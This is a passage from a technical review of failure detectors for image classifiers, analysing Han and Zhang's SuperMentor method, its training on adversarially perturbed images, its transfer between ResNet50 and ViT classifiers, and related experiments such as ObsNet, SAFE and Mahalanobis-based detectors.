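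L_r = −[c · log p + (1 − c) · log(1 − p)].

If a detector gives a 90% probability that the classifier is right, its loss is about 0.11 when the classifier is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, so training heavily penalises the detector's confident mistakes.

The other head imitates the classifier. It produces one logit per class, and its loss measures how far the resulting probabilities Q are from the classifier's probabilities P:

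L_d = KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pₖ · log(Pₖ / Qₖ).

This is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The general formula includes a temperature T that can flatten both sets of probabilities, but Han and Zhang set T to 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

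The imitation head is useful because a failure depends on both the picture and the classifier. A label of "wrong" shows that the classifier failed on a picture of a cat, but not whether it answered "dog" or "truck". The classifier's probabilities show which classes it favored for every training image, including those it gets right. A cat picture that receives 50% for "cat" and 45% for "dog" is nearly misclassified, and the detector can learn this even though the picture is labeled "right". Both heads use the same backbone, so what the imitation head learns about the classifier can improve the features that the other head uses.

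The total loss combines the two:

L = α · L_r + (1 − α) · L_d, with α = (n/N)^q.

Here *n* is the current epoch and *N* is the total number of epochs, which was 30. The weight α rises during training and reaches 1 in the last epoch, so the detector first learns more about how the classifier behaves and later concentrates on the classifier's mistakes. The exponent *q* controls how quickly α rises. Han and Zhang chose *q* separately for each image collection and, on ImageNet, for each backbone.

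| Detector | q | α at epoch 3 | α at epoch 15 | α at epoch 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, either backbone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, either backbone | 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 3 | 0.001 | 0.125 | 1 |
| ImageNet, ViT | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 1 |

With *q* = 3, the detector trains almost entirely on imitation for the first few epochs, and imitation still has 87.5% of the weight halfway through. With *q* = 0.1, predicting mistakes has most of the weight from the first epoch, and imitation's weight averages less than a tenth over the whole run. Han and Zhang picked, for each detector, a value that brought it close to its best performance. These values differ widely, which suggests that a developer with a new classifier would have to search for a suitable one.

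Han and Zhang's balanced batches contain 16 right and 16 wrong answers for the two CIFAR collections and 192 of each for ImageNet. A detector trained on such batches estimates the probability of failure as if half of all answers were wrong. If the classifier is wrong on 3% of images in use, a predicted failure probability of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 3%. The output can still rank images, but developers have to adjust it before reading it as a probability.

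### What imitation and the backbone contribute

Han and Zhang tested the imitation loss by removing it. They also tried a weaker version in which the detector learns which class the classifier chose but not the probabilities of the other classes. The detectors were ResNet50s and the base classifiers were ViTs. The figures are balanced accuracies averaged over unaltered images, four corruptions and four attacks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

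| Collection | No imitation | Imitating the chosen class | Imitating the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% ± 0.7 | 64.3% ± 0.3 | 64.9% ± 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 62.8% ± 0.1 | 63.6% ± 0.7 |
| ImageNet | 61.8% ± 0.4 | 62.5% ± 0.1 | 63.1% ± 0.2 |

On CIFAR-10, removing imitation cut the detector's accuracy from 64.9% to 59.3%, a loss of more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 1.3 on ImageNet. This may be because the backbone had already trained on ImageNet's classes, so imitating another network's outputs on them added less.

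Han and Zhang attribute the advantage of the full method to the extra information in the logits, but in the experiment most of the benefit came from learning the chosen class. The probabilities added only 0.6 to 0.8 points, which on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the variation between runs. Their argument is still sound in principle. Suppose the classifier gives 84% to "cat", 11% to "dog" and 4% to "frog", and the detector swaps the last two. Compared with a perfect imitation, a loss based only on the chosen class is unchanged, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.07.

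The choice of backbone made a bigger difference. For a ResNet50 classifier on CIFAR-10, detectors trained on attacked images averaged 73.1% with a ViT backbone and 61.9% with a ResNet50 backbone. The ViT backbone also did better on the other datasets and with ViT classifiers. SuperMentor therefore uses a ViT backbone. It is trained only on PIFGSM images with a perturbation bound of 1/255.

Han and Zhang attribute the gain to the ViT's self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image to one another. As evidence, they found that small random changes to the detectors' weights reduced the accuracy of the ViT detectors less. This shows that the ViT detectors are more stable, but not that self-attention is the cause. Another possible cause is that the ViT is better at recognising objects, as its higher accuracy as a base classifier suggests. A detector that can tell more reliably what a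 picture shows can better judge whether another network has misclassified it.

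## What the detector learns: perturbation size and a change of classifier

Han and Zhang trained separate detectors on unaltered, corrupted and attacked images and tested each one on all three kinds. The detectors trained on attacked images did better on average than the others. Two of Han and Zhang's experiments help explain what these detectors learned from the attacked images. One varies the size of the perturbation, and the other tests already trained detectors on the mistakes of a different classifier.

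### Larger perturbations make worse training images

Han and Zhang attacked CIFAR-10 images with PIFGSM at bounds of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and trained a detector with a ViT backbone on each set. The base classifier was a ResNet50. The detectors' balanced accuracy fell as the bound grew, from 74.3% at 1/255 to 49.7% at 8/255, which is no better than guessing. These figures are averages over unaltered images, four corruptions and four attacks. In an earlier version of the paper, which divided the images differently, accuracy fell similarly, from 78.0% to 51.7%.

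The detector very likely became worse at natural failures too, not only on the four of nine test sets that contain attacked images. The average fell by 24.6 points, which is a total of about 221 points over nine sets. If the whole drop had come from the four attacked sets, they would have lost about 55 points each on average and ended far below guessing.

Reducing the perturbation bound must stop helping at some point above zero, because at zero the "attacked" images are just the originals, and only about 3% of those are mistakes. Of the four bounds tested, 1/255 was the best, but an untested one might work better.

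Han and Zhang ran a parallel experiment with speckle noise, which is random noise that is stronger in brighter pixels and not designed to fool the classifier. They set its standard deviation to 0.01, 0.06, 0.15 and 0.6. The detector scored 67.42% at the weakest level, about the same at the next, and 49.66% at the strongest. They attribute the last figure to CIFAR-100, but the plot they describe covers only CIFAR-10, so the label is probably a mistake. If it is correct, the scores for the weakest and strongest noise come from different datasets.

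### Three explanations for the drop

Han and Zhang's explanation is that small perturbations keep images close to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a weak attack makes the classifier label one cat photograph "dog" but fails on a similar one. The detector can learn from this pair roughly where the classifier's answer changes. With a bound of 8/255, PIFGSM can push both photographs far into the region the classifier labels "dog", and the detector can no longer learn this from the pair.

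Another of Han and Zhang's results fits this account poorly, because PIFGSM images made the best training set even though Carlini-Wagner images should lie closest to the boundary. Their fixed *c* may have made the Carlini-Wagner changes larger than necessary, but closeness to the boundary is still unlikely to be the only thing that matters.

The drop could also come from a shortage of correct predictions, the reverse of the original shortage of mistakes, because a strong attack leaves few of them. Even FGSM, a single-step attack, made one CIFAR-10 network misclassify most test images at a larger bound. If the classifier still got 1% of the 7,000 training images right after an attack at 8/255, the detector would have 70 correct predictions to learn from, and the balanced batches would repeat each of them about 100 times.

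Perturbations of 8/255 would also change what the label means, because "wrong" would apply to nearly every picture, including those the classifier easily gets right without an attack. The detector would learn to accept only pictures that withstand a strong attack, and would flag almost all ordinary images. Its balanced accuracy would then be close to 50% even if it ranked images well, so AUROC would be more informative.

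The third possible explanation is the noise itself. At 8/255, PIFGSM covers the picture with a blotchy pattern that natural failures lack, and a detector trained on such pictures might not cope with clean ones. The speckle experiment is evidence that noise of this size does not ruin training on its own. Speckle with a standard deviation of 0.06 typically changes a mid-grey pixel by about 0.03, which is close to 8/255, and the detector trained on it did about as well as the one trained on the weakest speckle. This result fits both the boundary and shortage explanations, because random noise mostly cancels out and so changes few of the classifier's answers. PIFGSM's pattern might still do more harm than speckle, since it is smoother and differs systematically from image to image.

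Three altered training sets would separate the explanations. The table gives the accuracy that each explanation predicts, if it alone accounts for the drop.

| Training set | Distance from the boundary | Shortage of right answers | Visible noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 attacks, with each successful one moved back to just past the boundary and random blotches added to restore the noise | near 74% | near 50% | near 50% |
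| 1/255 attacks, with right answers dropped at random until as few remain as at 8/255 | near 74% | near 50% | near 74% |
| 1/255 attacks, with random blotches of up to 8/255 added | near 74% | near 74% | near 50% |

Intermediate results would mean that the drop has more than one cause, which seems likely. The attack's success rate at each bound would by itself help to tell the causes apart. For instance, if PIFGSM at 4/255 still left a third of the answers correct, a shortage of correct answers could not explain much of the drop at that bound.

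### What the loss landscape measures

Han and Zhang also support the boundary explanation with an analysis of loss landscapes. A network's loss depends on its weights *w* and on the image *x*. To draw a loss landscape, researchers keep the images fixed, move the weights in a random direction *d*, and plot

L(w + a · d, x)

for different distances *a*. A decision boundary concerns the opposite case, in which the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

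Han and Zhang changed the detector's weights and kept the classifier and the images fixed. Their analysis therefore measures the detector's stability and gives no information about the position of the classifier's boundary.

They also infer from the high accuracy of detectors trained on attacked images that those images lie near the boundary. That is a reasonable guess, but the inferred closeness cannot then be used as evidence that closeness causes the accuracy. Developers could measure closeness independently by using DeepFool to estimate how far unaltered, corrupted and attacked images lie from the boundary. If the boundary explanation is right, the training sets with the most images close to the boundary should produce the best detectors.

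### Testing the detectors on another classifier

Han and Zhang trained 324 detectors, with three runs for each combination of nine kinds of training image, three image collections, two base classifiers and two detector backbones. They then tested every detector on the base classifier it had not been trained on, using detectors trained on the ResNet50's mistakes to predict the ViT's, and vice versa.

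Most detectors lost little accuracy when the classifier changed. The table gives balanced accuracies from the earlier version of the paper, averaged over all nine kinds of training image and all nine test sets. The number before each arrow is for the original classifier, and the number after it is for the other one.

| Detector backbone | Change of classifier | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
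| ResNet50 | ResNet50 → ViT | 60.3% → 59.4% | 65.6% → 64.4% |
| ResNet50 | ViT → ResNet50 | 60.7% → 58.7% | 64.4% → 63.6% |
| ViT | ResNet50 → ViT | 68.8% → 67.7% | 74.4% → 71.7% |
| ViT | ViT → ResNet50 | 69.7% → 67.1% | 72.0% → 71.3% |

The losses from changing the classifier range from 0.7 to 2.7 points. They look small partly because some of the detectors were weak to begin with. As a share of the detectors' advantage over guessing, the losses are between 3% and 19%. They are also not just noise, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell in 32 of the 36 combinations of training images, backbone and direction.

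Detectors trained on attacked images lost more than the others when the classifier changed. When CIFAR-10 detectors with a ViT backbone were moved from the ViT classifier to the ResNet50, those trained on attacks fell by 4.3 points on average, and those trained on unaltered or corrupted images fell by 1.3. In the opposite direction, the losses were 2.0 and 0.4 points. The detectors trained on attacks had apparently learned something specific to one classifier, but most of what they had learned carried over, and they still did better than the detectors trained on natural mistakes.

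### Shared weaknesses or hard images

Han and Zhang conclude that the ResNet50 and the ViT make similar mistakes when trained on the same data. If so, the detector may have learned the weaknesses of one classifier, and it transfers because the other classifier shares them. Alternatively, the detector may have learned which images are hard for almost any classifier, such as a half-hidden animal or a photograph of several objects with only one correct label. It would then transfer even between classifiers with different weaknesses, as long as both tend to misclassify hard images.

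The classifiers share many mistakes. Among the 15,000 unaltered held-out ImageNet photographs, there were 2,225 that both got wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, there would have been only about 660.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe a measure called error consistency, which corrects for chance in this way:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

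Here c_obs is the share of images on which the two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Two independent classifiers that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so c_exp would be 82%. A *k* of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a *k* of 1 means the classifiers fail on the same images. For the ResNet50 and the ViT, c_obs is 87.2% and c_exp is 66.4%, which gives a *k* of 0.62. The measure doesn't depend on which wrong answer each classifier gives, so if one labels a cat "dog" and the other labels it "fox", they count as agreeing.

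Other researchers have found similar overlaps. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) counted how many networks classified each validation image correctly, and it includes examples from ImageNet and CIFAR-100 that every network got wrong. In *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026), ten models labelled the pixels of a hyperspectral image, which records many wavelengths of light at each point. Of the pixels that at least one model got wrong, 30% were missed by seven or more. In one run, all ten models missed the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of their wrong answers there were the same mistake, labelling one particular class as another. The models almost never made the reverse mistake, so the shared errors had a specific cause and were not just the result of poor images.

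Images on which the classifiers disagree can show what the detector has learned. If it has learned the ResNet50's particular weaknesses, it should flag images that only the ResNet50 gets wrong and accept images that only the ViT gets wrong. If it has instead learned which images are hard in general, it should flag both kinds.

Han and Zhang report results for these groups from SuperMentor, which they trained on the ResNet50's answers. They count the images that it "correctly predicted", but do not say what counts as correct when the classifiers disagree. The table assumes the most plausible interpretation, that "correct" means "flagged as a failure" in every group. Scoring against the ViT would mean that the detector accepted 78.0% of the unaltered images that only the ResNet50 got wrong, even though it was trained to flag such mistakes. If they scored it against the ResNet50, it accepted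 76.5% of the images that only the ViT got wrong, but they cite that figure as evidence that the detector generalises to the ViT, which makes sense only if it flagged those images. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Images | Flagged when both are wrong | Flagged when only the ResNet50 is wrong | Flagged when only the ViT is wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.7% | 78.0% | 76.5% | 0.62 |
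| Speckle noise | 86.4% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 0.46 |
| Gaussian blur | 88.0% | 82.6% | 84.8% | 0.61 |
| Spatter | 82.4% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 0.61 |
| Saturation | 84.5% | 78.8% | 81.2% | 0.57 |
| PGD | 80.7% | 53.2% | 71.8% | 0.48 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 77.0% | 61.4% | 70.3% | 0.44 |
| Jitter | 72.2% | 67.9% | 63.8% | 0.47 |

On unaltered images, SuperMentor flagged the two kinds of unshared mistake almost equally often. The 1.5-point difference could be chance, since only 561 images fooled the ViT alone. In five of the eight rows, it flagged the ViT's own mistakes more often than those of the classifier it had trained on. Its balanced accuracy on ImageNet was about 70% and its catch rate was 78%, so it must have accepted roughly 60% of the images that the ResNet50 got right, rather than simply flagging everything. A detector of hard images would produce this pattern.

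A detector that flagged all three groups of mistakes at the rates in the first row would lose only one or two points of balanced accuracy on unaltered images when the classifier changed from the ResNet50 to the ViT. The small transfer losses therefore don't show that the detector had learned anything specific about the ResNet50.

SuperMentor's training may partly explain the result. On ImageNet, imitation had little weight in its loss, so training did little to make it learn how the ResNet50 differs from other networks. Imitation had much more weight in training the CIFAR-10 detectors, and their larger drops in performance after training on attacks suggest that they learned some of those differences. Han and Zhang do not break down the CIFAR-10 mistakes in the same way, so this comparison remains to be made.

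### Replacing the base classifier

Developers often replace a classifier with a better one and would like to keep the detector. If the detector has learned the old classifier's weaknesses, it remains useful only to the extent that the new classifier shares them. Developers can measure the two classifiers' error consistency on a set of labelled images and retrain the detector if the consistency is low.

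Changing the training data is likely to matter more here than changing the architecture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the same network trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which the photographs look like paintings. The two networks' mistakes were less alike than those of two different convolutional networks both trained on ImageNet. The paper suggests that flexible networks pick up the same shortcuts from the same data. It also found that a vision transformer's mistakes resembled those of a ResNet-50 more than those of BagNet-9, a network deliberately restricted to judging images from tiny patches. Han and Zhang's two classifiers were both flexible and trained on the same images, so theirs was an easy test of transfer, and using a classifier trained on different images would be a harder one.

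Backgrounds are one possible source of shared weaknesses. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) used one group of classifiers to find an especially hard pairing of objects with backgrounds, and tested it on others. The pairing lowered the estimated accuracy of all 18 new classifiers that qualified for the test, and of all 14 that qualified on a second set of images, though the drop could have been due to chance for three classifiers in each test. The classifiers that were weakest on ImageNet lost the most accuracy. A stronger replacement classifier may therefore have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

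If the detector has instead learned which images are hard, it will keep working with many classifiers but raise more false alarms as they improve. The ViT correctly classified 1,352 unaltered images that the ResNet50 had got wrong. SuperMentor flagged 1,055 of them, which were correct warnings about the ResNet50 but would be false alarms about the ViT. In line with this, the ImageNet detectors with a ViT backbone lost 2.7 points when moved to the more accurate ViT classifier, and only 0.7 points in the other direction.

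Such a detector also gives limited help in deciding when to use a backup classifier. Suppose SuperMentor monitors the ResNet50, and the system sends every flagged image to the ViT. The ResNet50 misclassified 2,805 of the flagged images. The ViT would correct 1,055 of these and get the other 1,750 wrong too. It would also misclassify 429 flagged images that the ResNet50 got right, so the net gain is 626 correct answers out of 15,000. A person who checked the flagged images might do much better, because people do not necessarily fail on the same images.

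Backups of this kind may become less useful as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. They used a refined version of error consistency that also compares the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers. Their evidence comes from text questions, but *Ten Architectures, One Error* found a similar pattern in hyperspectral images, where the average overlap in mistakes between two models was 0.471 across all ten models and 0.537 among the four strongest. If ordinary image classifiers follow the same trend, a detector will transfer more easily from one classifier to another, but a second classifier will correct fewer of the first one's failures.

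A detector can also share the classifier's blind spots. Goel and colleagues had language models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Han and Zhang's detectors start from backbones trained on ImageNet, so they share much of their training data with the ImageNet classifiers. Han and Zhang's results give no consistent sign that sharing an architecture makes this worse. On ImageNet, both the ViT and ResNet50 detectors did worse with the ViT classifier than with the ResNet50 classifier, while on CIFAR-10 both did slightly better with the ViT. This comparison would not reveal blind spots from shared training data, because every detector and classifier in it would have them.

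## Tests of transfer in other settings

Several other groups have trained detectors on attacked inputs and tested them on other kinds of failure, such as unfamiliar objects, difficult photographs and degraded images. Most of this work dates from before 2025. Such a test supports transfer if the detector does better than the same detector trained without attacks, and if the images it should flag come from the same source as the images it should accept. If the sources differ, the detector can succeed by telling them apart. Few of the experiments meet both conditions.

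### Unfamiliar objects in street scenes

The street-scene detector of Besnier and colleagues, ObsNet, reads the image and the activations of a segmentation network and predicts which pixels that network has labelled wrongly. ObsNet has the same architecture as the segmentation network and starts from a copy of its weights. To create mistakes, Besnier and colleagues applied FGSM inside a random shape and left the rest of the image alone:

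x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(Seg(x), y)) · Ω(x).

Here Seg(x) is the segmentation network's output, L is its loss, and Ω(x) is a mask that equals 1 inside the shape and 0 outside. The attacked shape stands in for an unknown object because the network mislabels one connected region of an otherwise normal scene.

The test scenes contained objects absent from the training images. The last two columns give the FPR95, with wrongly labelled pixels as the positives.

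| Test scenes | Unknown objects | Training images | Without attacks | With attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with pasted animals | 19 species | 367 | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| Simulated towns | 250 kinds, such as dinosaurs and helicopters | 5,125 | 50.1% | 44.7% |
| Real photographs | motorcycles and trains | 6,688 | 62.4% | 60.3% |

The comparison is fair because the two versions of ObsNet differ only in whether they trained on attacks. But the figures aren't limited to unknown objects, since the wrong pixels also include ordinary mistakes, for instance along the edges of cars.

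The attacks helped most with the pasted animals (9.6 points) and least in the real photographs (2.1 points). Pasting leaves a sharp outline around the animal, and so does an attack confined to a random shape. ObsNet may have learned to flag such outlines, which a motorcycle photographed in the street does not have. The photographs with pasted animals also had by far the smallest training set, so natural mistakes were scarcest there and adding attacks could help most.

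The gain was smaller in the real photographs than in the simulation. Besnier and colleagues used the same attack settings and similar numbers of training images for both, so a shortage of training images cannot explain the difference. The choice of unknown objects might explain it, since a dinosaur on a simulated road looks like nothing in the training images, while a motorcycle in a real photograph looks much like a bicycle. Chance may also play a part, because the real test set has only 361 images and Besnier and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs.

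On the real photographs, ObsNet with attacks merely matched an ensemble of three segmentation networks, and softmax confidence was not far behind at 63.5%. With a more accurate segmentation network, ObsNet's FPR95 was 58.8%, against 60.3% for softmax confidence. ConfidNet, which trains without attacks, did worse than softmax confidence in that test, at 64.5%. Besnier and colleagues attribute this to ConfidNet having fewer errors to learn from, a shortage that attacks are supposed to relieve.

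### Why the attacks had to be local

Besnier and colleagues also varied the attacked region, using the photographs with pasted animals. They tried two versions of the attack, one that lowers the probability of the network's predicted class and one that raises the probability of another class chosen at random. Without attacks, the FPR95 was 54.2%.

| Attacked region | Lowering the current answer | Raising another class |
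|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 53.2% | 51.9% |
| Scattered pixels | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| All pixels of one class | 45.6% | 46.8% |
| A square | 47.4% | 45.5% |
| A random shape | 44.6% | 44.6% |

Attacking the whole image, as Han and Zhang did, improved the FPR95 by only 1.0 or 2.3 points. Attacking scattered pixels had no effect in one version and made results worse in the other. Most of the benefit therefore came from confining the attack to a connected region, and Besnier and colleagues believe the benefit depends on the region's location and shape.

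If so, the adversarial perturbation may be unnecessary. One could test this by filling the same random shapes with pieces of unrelated photographs, which would also cause mistakes. If ObsNet then performed as well as before, an attack would be one of several ways to disturb a region.

Another advantage of local attacks is that the pixels outside the shape still supply plenty of correct labels. This may be why large perturbations did less damage here than in Han and Zhang's experiments. ObsNet did best with an ε of 0.02, about five steps of an 8-bit image if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and still did reasonably well with much larger values. Han and Zhang's detector was no better than guessing at eight steps. An image classifier gives only one label per image, so a local attack cannot leave other labels in the same image correct. ObsNet is therefore good evidence that artificial mistakes can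 help a detector find natural ones, but weak evidence that the whole-image attacks used on classifiers would help.

### Unfamiliar objects in photographs

Whole-image attacks worked better in *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022), which monitored an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object and names it. The paper trained a small network on the activations inside each box, taken from four layers, to tell clean images from their FGSM versions. It then used this network to recognise objects of classes missing from the training data. On OpenImages photographs, the network had an FPR95 of 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for the best earlier method.

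Wilson and colleagues chose the four layers because unfamiliar inputs disturb them. Each layer rescales its values using averages calculated on the training data, so an input that does not fit those averages can produce abnormally large values. An FGSM perturbation may disturb the same layers, and a network trained to detect the disturbance would then flag both kinds of input. An ordinary mistake on a familiar-looking object may not disturb them.

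Wilson and colleagues changed the activations, the training data and the type of detector all at once, so the improvement over earlier methods does not show how much the attacks contributed. The familiar and unfamiliar objects also came from different sources. The familiar ones came from a standard photograph collection or a set of driving scenes, and the unfamiliar ones came from two other collections, so a network that could distinguish dashboard camera images from web photographs would have done well on the driving scenes without recognising anything as unfamiliar.

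An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, directly compares attacked images with real unfamiliar ones as material for tuning a detector. Their detector measures how far an image's features f(x) lie from the average features μ of the nearest class:

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

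The matrix Σ describes how much the features normally vary and how they vary together, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training images hardly differ. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance with a minus sign, so a low score marks an unfamiliar image. Lee and colleagues calculated this score at several depths of the classifier and took a weighted sum. In one version, they tuned the weights and the size of a small perturbation that they added to every test image on 1,000 images from the foreign collection used in the test. In the other, they tuned both on FGSM images.

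The table gives the share of foreign images that each score detected while wrongly rejecting 5% of familiar ones. The classifiers are 34-layer ResNets.

| Classifier | Foreign images | Softmax confidence | Tuned on foreign images | Tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 32.5% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet pictures | 44.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 45.4% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
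| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 20.3% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet pictures | 20.4% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 18.8% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

For CIFAR-10, tuning the detector on FGSM images worked nearly as well as tuning it on real foreign images in two of the three tests. For CIFAR-100 it worked much worse, although the detector still caught at least twice as many foreign images as softmax confidence did. Most of that advantage probably comes from the averages and the matrix, which Lee and colleagues calculated from ordinary training images. They used the attacks only to set a few weights and the size of the added perturbation.

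Tuning on attacks can also leave a detector worse than plain softmax confidence, which needs no tuning. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN, an earlier method that perturbs the image slightly and then measures softmax confidence, in the same two ways. When the CIFAR-100 classifier was shown house numbers, ODIN caught 62.7% of them after tuning on foreign images but only 12.2% after tuning on FGSM images. Plain softmax confidence caught 20.3%.

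The detector's weights did not always transfer well to other attacks either. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the AUROC on DeepFool images was 91.6% when Lee and colleagues trained the weights on DeepFool and 78.1% when they trained them on FGSM. On Carlini-Wagner images, it was 95.8% with weights trained on Carlini-Wagner and 93.9% with weights trained on FGSM.

None of these tests measures whether a detector catches the classifier's mistakes on familiar images. The classifier gets some of those images wrong, but the scoring counts a detector as correct when it accepts them.

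### Photographs chosen because they fool a classifier

*Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples* (Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a detector of artificial adversarial examples also recognises natural ones. The natural examples came from ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 of ImageNet's classes.

The collection is unusually difficult because of how its makers chose the photographs. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes how they gathered pictures that people had uploaded to websites and ran a ResNet-50 on them. They deleted every picture that the network classified correctly or misclassified with low confidence, then removed pictures containing several objects by hand. The network misclassified the remaining pictures with high confidence, so softmax confidence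 is badly suited to catching these errors. Methods that protect classifiers against synthetic degradation have also helped little on this collection. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), one training technique that mixes information from different images raised accuracy only to 5.5%.

Agarwal and colleagues took 3,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set as their clean images and used several methods to make altered copies of each. They also took 3,000 photographs from ImageNet-A. For each method they trained five detectors, each built on a different pretrained network, to separate the altered images from the clean ones. They labelled the images "attacked" or "clean", regardless of whether a classifier got them right.

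Two of the methods do not use a classifier. They filter an image, subtract the result from the original to extract its fine detail, then either add that detail to the original or subtract it. With a blurring filter, adding the detail sharpens the image and subtracting it blurs it. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five networks, with the average in brackets.

| Altered images | Trained on these, tested on ImageNet-A | Trained on ImageNet-A, tested on these |
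|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55–76% (69%) | 52–58% (54%) |
| FGSM | 59–76% (70%) | 53–64% (59%) |
| DeepFool | 55–71% (62%) | 55–60% (56%) |
| Fine detail added | 68–89% (75%) | 66–73% (70%) |
| Fine detail subtracted | 71–82% (76%) | 62–73% (66%) |

A difference in image source could produce much of the 69% average for PGD, which would otherwise suggest modest transfer. The images to be accepted came from ImageNet and the images to be flagged came from websites, so they may differ in camera, compression or resizing. If the web photographs contain slightly more fine noise, a detector that has learned to flag the noise left by PGD would give them higher scores, whether or not a classifier gets them wrong.

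Training on ImageNet-A and testing on PGD images removes this difference, because the PGD images are altered copies of ImageNet photographs. The average falls to 54%, close to guessing. These detectors did better on the images with added or subtracted detail, which are also copies of ImageNet photographs, so they seem to respond partly to how sharp a picture is. Detectors trained on those filtered images also did better on ImageNet-A than detectors trained on PGD images, although nobody had designed the filtered images to fool a particular classifier. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the filtered images and ImageNet-A share characteristics. Shared fine detail would be enough to explain the result, even if the mistakes were not similar.

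The experiment could also understate transfer because of its clean images. Agarwal and colleagues picked these 3,000 images at random, and a classifier as accurate as Han and Zhang's ResNet50 would misclassify about 700 of them. A good failure detector would flag those images, but the experiment would count the flags as errors.

The photographs deleted during the construction of ImageNet-A could have provided a better test. Many of them came from the same websites as the photographs that were kept, and the ResNet-50 classified them correctly. A detector that accepted them and flagged the photographs in ImageNet-A would have to respond to something other than the source.

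### Ordinary errors and degraded images

Aigrain and Detyniecki trained Introspection-Net, a detector that takes logits as input, on a mixed set that included attacked images, foreign images, noise and a group called "errors". The table compares its AUROC on CIFAR-10 with that of softmax confidence.

| Failures to be separated from ordinary images | Softmax confidence | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|
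| Basic iterative method | 14.4% | 97.9% |
| FGSM | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| DeepFool | 95.0% | 89.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.6% | 99.7% |
| "Errors" | 67.6% | 69.8% |

The gain is very large on the iterative attack but small on errors. Because their classifiers made few mistakes on unaltered images, Aigrain and Detyniecki created errors by pasting black patches of 7 × 7 pixels onto test images and keeping the images that the classifier then got wrong. Such a patch covers about 5% of a CIFAR-10 image. These errors are therefore closer to corruption errors, and the experiment includes no test on in-domain errors.

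The experiment also does not test transfer, because the training set contained 700 examples of each kind of failure in the table. Introspection-Net was trained on patched images and still gained only 2.2 points on them. Unlike patched images, iterative attacks apparently leave an easily learned pattern in the logits.

ObsNet did better on ordinary errors. On the street scenes without pasted animals, Besnier and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 47.7% for ObsNet, compared with 52.2% for ConfidNet and 61.9% for softmax confidence. They didn't repeat this test with an ObsNet trained without attacks, so ObsNet's lead over ConfidNet could come from its access to the activations or its larger architecture rather than from the attacks.

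Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, took another approach. They retrained the classifier itself to be unsure about attacked images, so that its softmax confidence could serve as the failure score. Half of each training batch was clean and half was attacked, with a bound of 0.03, or about 8/255. For an attacked image, the classifier's target was a mixture of the true class and an even spread over all K classes:

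target = λ · (true class) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for each class), with λ = (1 − d/ε)¹⁰,

where *d* is the largest change to any pixel value. With ten classes and a change of a tenth of the bound, λ is 0.35 and the true class has a target probability of 41%. At half the bound, λ is 0.001, so every class has a target of about 10%.

Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejected 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. They then counted its errors among the images it accepted. Their standard adversarial training used similar attacked images but trained the classifier to give the true class with full confidence.

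| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean error, no rejection | Clean error after rejection | Error on corrupted images after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 8.3% | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 16.6% | 15.5% | 16.2% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 10.1% | 6.7% | 8.5% |

The training used only attacked and clean images, so the lower error on corrupted images (8.5% against 12.3%) is evidence of transfer to noise, blur and similar effects. The size of the transfer is hard to judge because the error is measured only on accepted images. A classifier can lower this error by rejecting a large share of the corrupted images, including many that it would have classified correctly. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues showed no comparable benefit in the same test, with an error of 12.4% after rejection, even though its base classifier was more accurate than the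 others on clean images.

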